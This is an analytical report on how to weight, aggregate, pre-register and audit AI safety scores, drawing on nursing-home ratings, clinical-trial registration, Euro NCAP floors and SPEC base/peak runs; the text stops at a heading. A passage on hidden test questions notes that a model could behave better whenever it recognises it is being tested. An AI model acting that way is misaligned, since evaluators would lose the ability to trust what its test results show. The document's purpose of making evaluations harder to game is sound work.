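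Whoever runs the menu could assign profiles according to a product's use. If two profiles fit, the rules could require the clinic to publish both scores or only the lower one. Publishing only the lower score is simpler for readers but harsh on products that fall between categories. It would give the clinic 67.8, well below the fair score. A profile for teenage health would fix that case, but a longer menu would also give other deployers more profiles to choose from, unless someone else assigned them.

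Research on nursing homes gives some support for showing two scores. Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Consumer Rankings With Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services Five-Star Rankings*, rated 10,676 nursing homes twice from the same seven measures, once with the official experts' method and once with weights from a survey of residents and relatives. The two overall ratings were identical for 42% of homes and within one star for about 83%. About 17% of homes got five stars from both. The researchers recommend publishing both ratings so that people can decide whose judgement they trust or look for homes that do well on each.

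Neither nursing-home rating used weights that the homes had picked, so agreement between two AI scores would be less reassuring if the deployer had chosen the weights for one of them. A gap between the scores is also hard to interpret. The hospital in the first example has a good reason to report 84.6 beside a common score of 72, but a reader who saw only those two numbers couldn't tell the hospital from a deployer that had picked its weights to look good. The deployer should therefore have to publish its weights and the reasons for them along with both scores.

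The menu and the common score work better together. If the clinic had to show the common score beside every profile that fitted its chatbot, readers would see 72, 84.6 and 67.8. They would learn that the model is much better at getting facts right than at giving answers suitable for teenagers, which a parent would probably want to know.

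## Who could set common weights, and by what method?

A common score needs the same weights for every product, so someone other than the individual deployer has to set them. The main candidates are developers acting together, independent evaluators, standards bodies, regulators and panels of the public. Each could be captured, meaning that the companies it judges, or others with a stake in the result, gain control of its decisions.

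| Weight-setter | What it knows | What it gains | Whom it answers to | How it could be captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers jointly | How models fail and how people use them | Good scores for its members | Owners and customers | The rated parties are already in charge |
| Independent evaluators | Test methods and results across companies | Funding, attention, influence | Funders and their own boards | Need for access or fees, or a cause of their own |
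| Standards bodies | Measurement, and what industry can achieve | Wide adoption, membership fees | Members | Companies with staff to spare fill the committees |
| Regulators | Incidents and confidential records | Public trust, fewer scandals | Legislatures and courts | Lobbying, or pressure from a government |
| Panels of the public | What people fear and value | Very little | Often only the organiser | Choice of members and of what they read |

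### Developers and standards bodies

Competing developers wouldn't agree on every weight. A company whose model refuses a lot would want over-refusal to count for little, and its rivals would want the opposite. But they would all benefit from a low weight on anything they all do badly.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies in six areas. Grades are lowest in "existential safety", which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI. The best grade there is D+, and six companies fail. If the index dropped this area and averaged the other five, Anthropic's overall grade would rise from C+ to B- and OpenAI's from C to C+.

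AILuminate is the closest existing case of an industry setting common weights for itself, although academics and others also took part. MLCommons, which produced it, is classed as a trade association for US tax purposes, and its board balances academia, small companies and large companies. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a working group open to anyone made the design decisions by consensus. Most participants were researchers and engineers, many of them from companies such as Nvidia, Google and Meta. MLCommons held no public comment period, which the paper lists as a limitation. Companies that sponsored the work could choose to appear in the first results.

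AILuminate weights its 12 hazard categories equally because the firms that wrote its prompts were told to spread them evenly across the categories. The "specialised advice" category covers health, law, finance and elections, while defamation has its own category. If the four topics share their prompts equally, health advice counts for 1/48 of the overall grade and defamation for 1/12.

The choice of reference system matters too, because four of the five grades depend on it. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems that are small (under 15 billion parameters) and more or less free to download, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. This guarantees that at least two such systems earn "Good" or better, and the standard rises as small models improve. But "Good" then depends on what the industry has achieved rather than on how much harm is acceptable. If the reference system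 gave violating answers 10% of the time, a system that did so 12% of the time would still be rated "Good".

A standards body has some power over the companies that use its name. MLCommons can permanently ban a system if its developer breaks the rules, for example by advertising results for a version with different safeguards from the one tested.

MLCommons also has growing commercial ties. In February 2026, it announced an assurance programme built on AILuminate, with backing from KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm (MLCommons, 2026). Google develops models that AILuminate grades, and KPMG, an auditing firm, could gain from demand for assurance. These ties would make it awkward for MLCommons to adopt weights under which its backers' models scored badly, though they don't show that anyone has manipulated the grades.

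### Independent evaluators

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition of its index, its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts, all volunteers, gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute set no weights for the indicators within an area, so each expert decided which mattered most. The institute then averaged the experts' grades for each area and weighted the areas equally.

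Many of the weights therefore exist only in the reviewers' heads. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out what any reviewer emphasised. This secrecy makes the index harder for a company to game, but it also makes the weights impossible to challenge.

Because the areas are weighted equally, indicators tend to carry more weight in areas that have fewer of them. Existential safety has four indicators and information sharing has ten. A reviewer who treated the indicators within each area as equal would give each existential safety indicator 4.2% of the total and each information sharing indicator 1.7%.

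At the top of the table, the weights hardly matter. Anthropic leads in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI is ahead by less than one grade. OpenAI would come first overall only if risk assessment had more than half the total weight. Lower down, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud score 0.88 and 0.87 on a scale that runs to 4.3. Alibaba has the better grade for governance, so giving governance a little more weight would probably reverse their order.

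An evaluator can be independent of developers and still have interests of its own. The Future of Life Institute scores companies on 37 indicators. One is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The institute lists that statement among its own projects, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. These are only two indicators, and readers who disagree with them can see that they are included. But a company that answers every safety question well and opposes the institute's politics would still lose some credit.

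SaferAI, another nonprofit, scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It weighted the criteria by its own judgement of their importance, but gave the four groups of criteria (identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk) 25% each. It published the weights, along with a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees can recalculate the result.

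The recalculation is worth doing, because the top two are close. Anthropic scores 34% and OpenAI 33%. Anthropic leads by 14 points on governance, while OpenAI leads by an average of 3.3 points on the other three groups. The two therefore tie when governance has a weight of

3.3 / (3.3 + 14) = 19%

and OpenAI leads if the weight is any lower. It is hard to say why 25% for governance would be right and 18% wrong.

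G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%. A footnote discloses that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. G42 did best on governance, and Meta would overtake G42 if that group had a weight below about 14%. There is no sign that SaferAI chose the weights to help G42, and weighting the groups equally is an obvious default. Still, an evaluator that advises a company will naturally recommend what its own criteria reward, so the company may score higher without being any safer than a rival that took different advice.

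The Future of Life Institute also uses SaferAI's indicators for its safety-framework area, though its own reviewers do the grading. Because the indicators are shared, agreement between the two scores is weaker evidence than agreement between evaluators that had worked separately.

### Regulators and the public

A regulator can demand incident reports and test results that companies would not otherwise publish, so it has better information than most evaluators. Courts can overturn its decisions, which gives it clearer duties than a trade association. But a regulator can still get a weight wrong and face lobbying against correcting it, as happened with the EU's utility factor for plug-in hybrids.

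A government can also supply independent test results without choosing the weights. In July 2026 the US standards agency NIST, which is not a regulator, started a voluntary programme that tests AI models on data their developers haven't seen. The first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). If NIST extended the programme to safety tests, developers would no longer choose the prompts, but someone would still have to decide how much each result counts.

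Members of the public can judge better than engineers how bad a leaked medical record is compared with a wrong drug dose, but they would be much worse at judging whether a privacy test really measures leaks. Asking the people affected can also change the outcome, as it did for more than half the homes in the nursing-home comparison. The main risk with a panel is that its organiser can sway the result by choosing whom to invite and what they read beforehand.

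The AI Pluralism Index, which scores how far affected people can influence AI developers' decisions, has a mixed council instead. In *Measuring What Matters*, Mushkani describes its members as coming from research, civil society, industry, labour and policy. They serve limited terms, disclose conflicts of interest and stay out of decisions about their own organisations. Anyone can propose a change to the indicators. The council decides after a public comment period and records its reasons.

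The index is still a pilot, so these rules are largely untested. The rule on conflicts would also be hard to apply to weights, because a change in weights affects every company in the index, while a dispute over one company's score affects mainly that company. An industry member would have to sit out every vote on weights or take part in decisions about its own score.

AILuminate weights its 12 hazards equally, as the Future of Life Institute does its six areas, SaferAI its four groups and the AI Pluralism Index its four pillars. Equal weights may be so popular because an organization that uses them doesn't have to defend its values.

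### Five ways to derive weights

Suppose a body has to weight three components of a safety score for hospital assistants: accuracy about drug doses, privacy, and the share of harmless requests the model answers. Model A scores 92, 70 and 85 on them, and model B scores 88, 76 and 80.

The simplest method is to give each component a third of the weight. Another is point allocation. Each expert divides 100 points among the components, and the body averages the answers. Averages of 50, 35 and 15, for example, would give weights of 50%, 35% and 15%.

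With pairwise comparison, experts judge only two components at a time. Suppose they consider accuracy twice as important as privacy and four times as important as answering harmless requests, and privacy three times as important as answering harmless requests. These answers don't quite fit together, because two times three is six, not four. A common solution is to take the geometric mean of each component's comparisons, including one with itself:

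accuracy: (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2.00

privacy: (1/2 × 1 × 3)^(1/3) = 1.14

harmless requests: (1/4 × 1/3 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.44

Dividing each by their total gives weights of 56%, 32% and 12%.

To set weights by expected harm, the body multiplies the number of requests of each type by the damage from one failure. In a typical month, the hospitals might see 200 questions about doses, where one failure would cost $2,000, 500 requests that involve private records, where it would cost $1,000, and 10,000 harmless requests, where it would cost $10. The products are $400,000, $500,000 and $100,000, so the weights are 40%, 50% and 10%.

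Statistical methods derive the weights from the test results. One simple version gives more weight to components on which models' scores differ more. If three components have standard deviations of 2, 6 and 12 points across models, proportional weights would be 10%, 30% and 60%.

| Method | Accuracy | Privacy | Harmless requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 82.3 | 81.3 |
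| Point allocation | 50% | 35% | 15% | 83.3 | 82.6 |
| Pairwise comparison | 56% | 32% | 12% | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Expected harm | 40% | 50% | 10% | 80.3 | 81.2 |
| Statistical | 10% | 30% | 60% | 81.2 | 79.6 |

Model B wins only under expected harm, the only method here that accounts for how often each situation comes up. But the method isn't neutral, because Model A would win if the body put the cost of a leak below $700 instead of at $1,000. That figure depends largely on whether the body counts patients' distress or only the hospital's bills. The method's advantage is that this judgement is expressed as a number people can see and argue about.

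Equal weighting hides the judgement in how the list divides safety into components.

The results of point allocation and pairwise comparison depend on who the experts are. Both methods also have experts judge "importance", although a weight determines how much of a gain on one measure offsets a loss on another. With 50% on accuracy and 35% on privacy, a model can offset a 10-point loss in privacy with a 7-point gain in accuracy. An expert who gave privacy 35 points may never have considered whether that trade was acceptable. Pairwise comparison at least exposes inconsistent answers, but the formula then reconciles them without the experts choosing which one to change.

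Statistical weights are probably the hardest to defend for safety, although they look the most objective. Using them means assuming that what varies between models is what matters. If every model leaked records equally often, privacy would get no weight, however much damage the leaks did. The weights would also change whenever someone added a new model to the comparison.

The methods also suit different weight-setters. Deployers and developers have the logs needed to count situations, regulators have incident reports, and a public panel can judge severity but can't estimate frequency. Estimating expected harm therefore requires information from several of them, even if one body makes the final decision.

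### When two tests are nearly the same

Whichever body sets the weights, someone can change them indirectly by adding tests. If every test counts equally, adding a near-copy of the hospital score's privacy test would raise privacy's share from 33% to 50%. A company with a strong privacy result could propose the extra test in a standards committee and justify it as more thorough coverage.

Two exact copies of a test can simply split one test's weight. Near-copies are harder to handle. For example, if a rule treated tests as copies above a similarity of 0.9 and as separate below it, a tiny change to one test could shift a lot of weight.

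Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, offer a way to divide weight among tests according to their degree of similarity. The designer first chooses a measure of similarity, and a function then turns the similarities into weights. Every test must get some weight, near-copies must get similar weights, and a small change to a test must change its weight only a little. Adding a near-copy may reduce the weights of tests similar to it, but must leave the other weights almost unchanged.

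Their functions are elaborate, but a simpler formula shows the idea. Each test gets 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all the tests, counting 1 for itself, and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the two privacy tests have a similarity of 0.9 and the other two tests aren't similar to any other test. Each privacy test gets 1/1.9, or 0.53, before rescaling, and the others get 1 each. After rescaling, the privacy tests have 17% each and the others 33% each. Privacy's total share is 34%, almost what it was before the copy was added.

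Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that it is too strict to require that a group of near-copies always keep exactly the weight one of them would have had alone. With one distinct test and three similar ones, this rule gives the distinct test 1/2. If two of the similar tests are much closer to each other than to the third, the third gets 1/4 and the other two get 1/8 each. If all three are equally alike, each gets 1/6. As the three become almost identical, the two cases become nearly the same, but their weights still differ by the same amount.

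Clone-robust weighting also leaves the choice of similarity measure to the designer, and that choice is difficult for safety tests. Treating tests that rank models alike as copies is convenient, but it can group tests of separate harms. For example, a model that refuses to help with bombs may usually refuse to help with fraud as well, so the tests for bombs and fraud would share one test's weight even though the harms have different victims. Comparing subject matter avoids this, but someone has to decide what counts as the same subject. The method is good at stopping a company from filling a score with copies of a test, but it doesn't measure how important a topic is.

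### Combining rankings instead of scores

A body might try to avoid weights altogether by letting each test rank the models and then merging the rankings, as if the tests were voters. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of doing this is fully satisfactory. With at least two tests and three models, no rule can do all of the following:

- produce a consistent order from any possible set of rankings
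- place model A above model B whenever every test does
- decide the order of A and B only from how the tests rank those two
- prevent any one test from always deciding the result alone

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) shows how the problem arises with real results from HELM MMLU, a Stanford evaluation of language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. HELM MMLU records speed and answer length as well as accuracy. In formal logic, three older models had the following results.

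| Place | Accuracy | Speed | Shortness of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| 2nd | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| 3rd | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so a majority vote across the measures produces a cycle with no winner. Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects by searching over different sets of three measures. Cycles are therefore easy to find by searching, but a typical set of measures may not produce one.

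Ranking models by their average place avoids cycles but breaks the third condition. In world history, adding a version of Llama 2 to a list of 15 models moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below two models it had previously beaten. Llama 2 was the least accurate model on the list, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus, which therefore dropped a place on speed. New models caused such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects. On a safety leaderboard that worked this way, a developer could push a rival down by entering a weak model that beat the rival on one test.

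Arrow's theorem covers rules that must handle every possible set of rankings, but real tests don't produce every possible set. The problem doesn't arise if the rankings are "single-peaked", meaning that the models can be lined up in a single order so that each test ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Majority voting among an odd number of tests then always gives a consistent ranking.

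Safety tests could plausibly fit this pattern. Among three models ordered from strictest to most permissive, the strictest scores best on a test of harmful requests, the most permissive scores best on an over-refusal test, and the middle one might score best on a test of good judgement in borderline cases. The middle model then beats each of the others by two tests to one.

Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and measures in HELM MMLU. In 1,426 of them, or 41%, the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. Single-peaked rankings make majority voting consistent, as do two other patterns the paper identifies. A body could run the same check on its own safety tests before deciding whether to merge rankings, though a pattern that holds today might fail when new models are released.

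The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted average of scores, because the average uses more information than rankings contain. It reflects how far apart two models are on each test, and it assumes that points on different tests are comparable. If that assumption is fair, the order of models A and B depends only on their own scores, so adding a third model can't reverse it.

This holds only if the scale stays fixed. Suppose model A scores 90 and 60 on two tests, model B scores 80 and 65, and model C scores 70 and 62. With equal weights, A leads B by 75 to 72.5 on the original scale. If the body instead rescales each test so that the best model gets 100 and the worst gets 0, as the OECD does with countries, B leads A by 75 to 50. If model D then joins with scores of 75 and 20, the second test's range becomes much wider, A's rescaled result on it rises from 0 to 89, and A leads B by 94 to 75. Adding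 a weak model has reversed the order of A and B, even though their original scores haven't changed.

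## How can weights be fixed in advance and still be revised?

A weight-setter can publish its weights before anyone has seen the results, along with the dates on which it may change them. Nobody can then pick weights to suit a particular result, and developers know when to expect new ones. Publishing the weights isn't enough, because a developer may still be able to change the judge, the number of attempts or the list of results that count.

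### Committing before the tests

A full commitment would take six steps:

1. The weight-setter publishes the components, the weights, the configuration and the rules for excluding results.
2. It deposits a dated copy with an outside organisation.
3. An evaluator enters every test run in a public register before the run starts.
4. That evaluator, not the rated party, runs the tests.
5. The evaluator publishes the results of every run, component by component.
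6. The weight-setter announces revisions well ahead, and publishes old and new scores side by side for a while.

The exclusion rules determine which answers the evaluator may discard, for example because a connection failed or the answer made no sense. They need as much care as the weights, because in the study by Shaik, Li and Luo, how ambiguous answers were treated could alone move a small model several places in the ranking.

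The dated copy lets readers check that nobody has altered the plan. If the plan has to stay private for a while, the weight-setter can publish its hash, a short string calculated from the file. Changing even one weight would produce a different string.

A developer could still cheat by depositing ten sealed plans with different weight profiles and later revealing only the one that suited its results. The organisation that holds the plans therefore has to disclose how many each party has deposited, even if it keeps the contents private.

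A developer could also run the tests in secret and register its plan afterwards. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) calls this "post-registration" and suggests making the plan public so that others can comment on it. If reviewers insist on even small changes, a plan tailored to secret results may no longer fit those results. Writing the test items after the plan is registered would be a stronger safeguard, because the developer couldn't have run them beforehand.

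Without the register of runs, a developer could pay for ten complete tests and keep only the best score. In the earlier nine-component example, where an equal-weight score had a random error of 1.7 points, the best of ten scores would be 2.6 points too high on average.

Publishing the weights before testing keeps a developer from choosing weights that favour its lucky results, but doesn't always keep it from favouring its real strengths, because a developer often knows roughly how its next model will do. In the results that Deniz and colleagues published, the Qwen3.5 models with 9, 27, 35 and 122 billion parameters all scored between 98.7 and 99.5 for jailbreaks, and between 48.4 and 54.1 for privacy. If Alibaba set the weights for a similar model today, it would know before seeing the results that giving privacy a low weight would help its overall score. Such forecasts can be wrong, as when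 OpenAI's privacy score fell from 91.1 with GPT-4o to 69.4 with the model listed as GPT-5. But they are good enough that someone other than the developer should set the weights, even if the developer offers to publish its own early.

### What happened in clinical trials

Medical researchers have used this kind of commitment for decades. A trial of a heart drug can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure, so researchers who choose the main outcome after the trial have a good chance of finding something that improved. A 1997 US law led to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register where researchers declare their main outcome in advance.

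*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of heart drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

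Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the main outcome, between 12 and 14 of the trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, which is close to the old rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials using a placebo barely changed (60% before and 64% after), so a shift to comparing new drugs with effective older ones, which would make a benefit harder to show, doesn't fit. A retreat by industry doesn't fit either, since companies helped fund or supplied drugs for 23 of the 25 later trials. Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials.

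In this sample, every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the fall. Deaths offer a rough check, since researchers can't easily redefine them. Five of the 24 early trials that reported deaths found a significant reduction, compared with at most one of the 25 later ones. That difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that part of the fall had nothing to do with how researchers chose their outcomes.

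In cancer research, however, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, even after accounting for sample size, blinding and industry sponsorship. This may be because sponsors registered trials early when they expected good results. AI developers could do the same if registration were optional, so a register is much more useful if it covers every test.

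Someone also has to compare the registered plan with the final report, because a researcher can register one outcome and report another. Leaving this to the rated party would be unwise, because developers in Zhu's study of safety frameworks left many changes out of their own accounts.

### Proposals for AI evaluations

Carro and colleagues adapt the medical approach to AI. Their protocol has six phases: goals, design, planning, data collection, analysis and review. Evaluators deposit a time-stamped plan at the end of the third phase, before they collect any data, and explain every departure from it in the final report. The weights would belong in the analysis plan, which evaluators write during the design phase.

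The protocol lets evaluators adjust their analysis when they find unexpected patterns, as long as they disclose the change, and it lets them keep the plan private. That flexibility is reasonable in research, where a surprise may be the most interesting result. For a score that companies advertise, it would be safer to always publish the planned score, with any adjusted score beside it. There is also little evidence so far that the protocol works. Five of its six worked examples apply it to studies that others had already done, and the sixth is hypothetical, so they show that people can fill it in but not that it prevents selective reporting.

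*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for the reports that developers publish with new models. Developers would give the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results. They would also say what result would prove their conclusion wrong, and whether they had registered this in advance. A developer could apparently satisfy that last item by admitting that it hadn't. The checklist covers how tests are reported, not how good they are, and for now it applies only to benchmarks on chemical and biological risks.

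When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues sensibly suggest that the developer leave them out of the report, show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report. The same method would work for a plan that has to stay partly secret.

NIST published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide is voluntary and covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Princeton University researchers pointed out in their comments that the draft concentrates on what models can do, although it says many of its practices also apply to other properties, such as robustness. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of evaluators, referred readers to the NIST guide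 in its July advice. That advice does not cover adversarial testing of safeguards or the interpretation of results, two of the things a safety score most needs.

Few evaluators commit in advance, and none of the benchmarks in Reuel and colleagues' database linked to a registered plan. *PRML tamper-evident pre-commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding pitch, uses the same finding to argue for a file format that would make claims registered in advance checkable. Its author has an interest in that conclusion, but the lack of registered plans is real.

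### Who runs the tests

An evaluator that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient even when the weights are fixed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors define their own measures and criteria instead of just checking the ones a company has picked. It also recommends standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. It calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

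Developers could pay into a common fund that pays evaluators a fixed fee and assigns them at random, as Congress once considered for credit ratings. The fund could also pay a second evaluator to re-mark a sample of answers. If the first evaluator had wrongly passed 5% of answers, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of these errors 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). A single disagreement would prove little because honest evaluators also disagree, so the fund would first have to measure how often they normally do.

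### Car-safety ratings with a minimum in each area

Euro NCAP, a programme backed by several European governments and by motoring, consumer and insurance organisations, tests new cars and gives them up to five stars. Euro NCAP (2025) says it re-examines its criteria every three years, and its *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) keeps the test and assessment rules unchanged within each three-year period. The first version of its *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2025), which contains the 2026 rating rules, is dated June 2025, so carmakers had about half a year's notice.

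Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026) scores a car out of 100 in each of four areas and sets a minimum score in every area for each star rating. The minimum for five stars is 80, but in two areas it starts lower and rises over two years. The BMW iX3's results, which Autotouring reports, illustrate this.

| Area | BMW iX3 | Five-star minimum, 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe driving | 73 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
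| Crash avoidance | 82 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| Crash protection | 86 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Post-crash safety | 95 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The car earned five stars in 2026. With the same results, it would earn five in 2027 but four in 2028, when its 73 for safe driving would be too low for five stars. BMW could know this in advance because the rules already included the later minimums.

Euro NCAP has weights (20% each for safe driving and crash avoidance, 50% for crash protection and 10% for post-crash safety), but uses them only to choose the best cars in each class at the end of the year. Changing the weight for crash protection from 50% to 40% therefore wouldn't change any car's stars. A safety score for AI could likewise use floors to decide which models are acceptable and weights to rank those that pass.

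A floor on a category's score doesn't rule out a very low score on one part of it. The iX3 scored 17% for protecting the pelvis of a pedestrian or cyclist but made up for it elsewhere within crash protection. Another rule limits a car to four stars if any body region is rated red, but for people outside the car this applies only when every tested point in the region is red. An AI system could likewise meet a privacy floor despite a terrible result on medical records if it did well on email addresses.

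Euro NCAP also limits what a carmaker can do with the configuration. Its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) requires test cars to be the same as those on sale, have no prototype parts and be chosen at random. The programme normally tests the best-selling version and publishes the software version it tested. Carmakers can nominate cars, and whoever nominates a car pays for its tests.

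The sponsor normally chooses the laboratory too, but no brand may use the same one more than three times in a row. This is weaker than random assignment, though it stops a brand from always using one friendly laboratory. When a retest replaces a result that Euro NCAP considers invalid, the original result stays unpublished. An AI register should at least record that the first test took place and why the evaluator rejected it.

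### What a floor costs

Floors stop a developer from hiding a very bad result, whatever the weights are, but they need larger tests than averages do because a small error on one component can decide whether a model passes. Suppose a model's true score is 65 on each of nine components, the floor for each is 60, and each result has an independent random error of 5 points. The model would pass any one floor 84% of the time but all nine only about 21% of the time (0.84⁹). With 1,000 prompts per component, the error would be about 1.5 points and the model would pass all nine more than 99% of the time.

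Euro NCAP reduces the problem by letting up to 5 of a car's spare points in one area count towards a neighbouring one, mainly to make the rating more stable. The allowance is too small to make up for a serious weakness.

Someone who sets the floor after seeing the results can also use it to choose which models pass. Among aiXamine's top 20 models, eight score at least 60 on all nine services. Raising the floor to 62 removes three of them, including the model listed as Claude-4.5, which misses by 0.4 points on adversarial robustness. The weight-setter should therefore publish the floors at the same time as the weights. A floor on the total score alone, like the output floor for banks, could let a model pass despite a bad score on one component.

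### A fixed result beside a tuned one

Computer makers face a similar problem with configuration, because a program can run much faster when engineers tune it for one chip. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), which publishes widely used processor speed tests, therefore separates two kinds of result. In a "base" run of the new edition, SPEC CPU 2026, testers must use one compiler (the software that turns code into a working program) with the same settings for all 52 tests. In a "peak" run, they can tune the settings for each test, as heise online's *Most important server CPU benchmark gets an update after 9 years* explains. WikiChip notes that in the previous edition every report had to include the base result.

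The rated companies help run this system. SPEC (2026) lists AMD, Arm, Intel and Nvidia among the responsible committee's members. But tuning is at least visible, since a company can't present a peak result as a base one without breaking SPEC's rules. Among other things, the rules forbid using feedback from a trial run to optimise the program for a base run.

An AI score could have the same split. The base test would use the same prompts, number of attempts and judge for every model, and each model would have only its standard safeguards. In the tuned test, developers could add their own instructions and filters. Buyers would then see how much of a good result depends on additions that their own products might not include.

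Euro NCAP also lets a carmaker ask for a second rating that includes an optional safety pack, but the carmaker must ask before Euro NCAP selects the test cars. The carmaker can't advertise the higher rating alone unless the pack is standard in the country where it advertises. It must also commit to fitting the pack to at least half of the cars it sells while the rating is valid. A similar rule could require an AI developer that advertises a score with extra safeguards to show that at least half of its customers use them.

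### Publishing a range

If nobody can justify one exact set of weights, the weight-setter can fix limits instead and publish the lowest and highest scores that they allow. Suppose aiXamine's nine weights have the same limits as in the earlier example, half and twice an equal share. Claude-4.5 then gets its highest score when its three best components have 2/9 each and the other six have 1/18:

2/9 × (98.5 + 97.0 + 88.1) + 1/18 × 436.4 = 87.3

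where 436.4 is the sum of its other six results. Giving the most weight to its three worst components instead gives 72.4.

| Model | Least favourable weights | Equal weights | Most favourable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5 | 72.4 | 80.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5 | 75.9 | 81.8 | 86.8 |

Claude-4.5 would lead by half a point if each developer chose the weights that gave its own model the best score, but GPT-5 would lead by 3.5 points if each model were scored with its least favourable weights. Claude-4.5 would not lead under equal weights either.

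Two models' score ranges can overlap even when one model leads under all allowed weights, because the top of one range and the bottom of the other come from different weights. GPT-120B ranges from 73.1 to 85.2 and GPT-20B from 70.4 to 83.0, but when both are scored with the same weights, GPT-120B leads by at least 1.0 point under any weights within the limits. A comparison should therefore give the range of one model's lead over the other. GPT-5's lead over Claude-4.5 ranges from −2.2 to 5.2 points, so their order depends on the weights.

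The limits on the weights are also a choice. If each weight had to stay within 20% of an equal share, GPT-5 would always lead Claude-4.5 by at least 0.8 points. The weight-setter should publish the limits in advance and explain why it chose them. It should also prohibit advertising only the top of the range. The range reflects only disagreement about weights, so measurement error would widen it.

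### Hidden questions and random weights

Hidden test items stop a developer from training its model on the exact questions or writing a filter for them. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST's testing programme relies on hidden items to get more rigorous and objective results than public benchmarks give.

Keeping the test questions secret prevents outsiders from checking whether they are any good. The secrecy may also not last, because when an evaluator tests a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the questions pass through those servers and the developer could keep them. The evaluator can publish questions once it has retired them, and keep adding new ones.

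Adding new questions also helps to catch cheating. Suppose a model would normally pass 75% of a test but has memorised all the old questions, and the evaluator replaces a third of them. The model scores 100% on the remaining old questions and 75% on the new ones, or about 92% overall. The gap between the two scores reveals the memorisation, which the overall score would hide. This wouldn't catch a model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test, since it might recognise the new questions as a test too.

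A weight-setter could also draw the weights at random after developers have submitted their models. For example, it could choose three of the nine components by public lottery and give each of them 2/9 of the weight, and each of the other six 1/18. Nobody could then tailor the weights to a favoured model or lobby for a convenient change.

The cost is that luck can decide the ranking. Let T be the sum of GPT-5's leads over Claude-4.5 on the three chosen components, counting a deficit as negative. With these weights, GPT-5's overall lead is

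T/6 + 0.9 points

There are 84 ways to choose three components from nine, and Claude-4.5 would come out ahead in 11 of them (13%). The weight-setter would also have to name the lottery and its date beforehand. Otherwise, it could repeat the draw until it liked the result.

Random weights are less effective than they seem at preventing developers from training for the score. A developer that wants the highest score on average will train for the average weights, which it knows in advance. Here the average is one ninth for each component, so the developer would make the same choices as if the weight-setter had announced equal weights. A random draw is probably most useful when people already accept several weight profiles as equally reasonable and don't trust anyone to choose between them.

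### Changing the weights later

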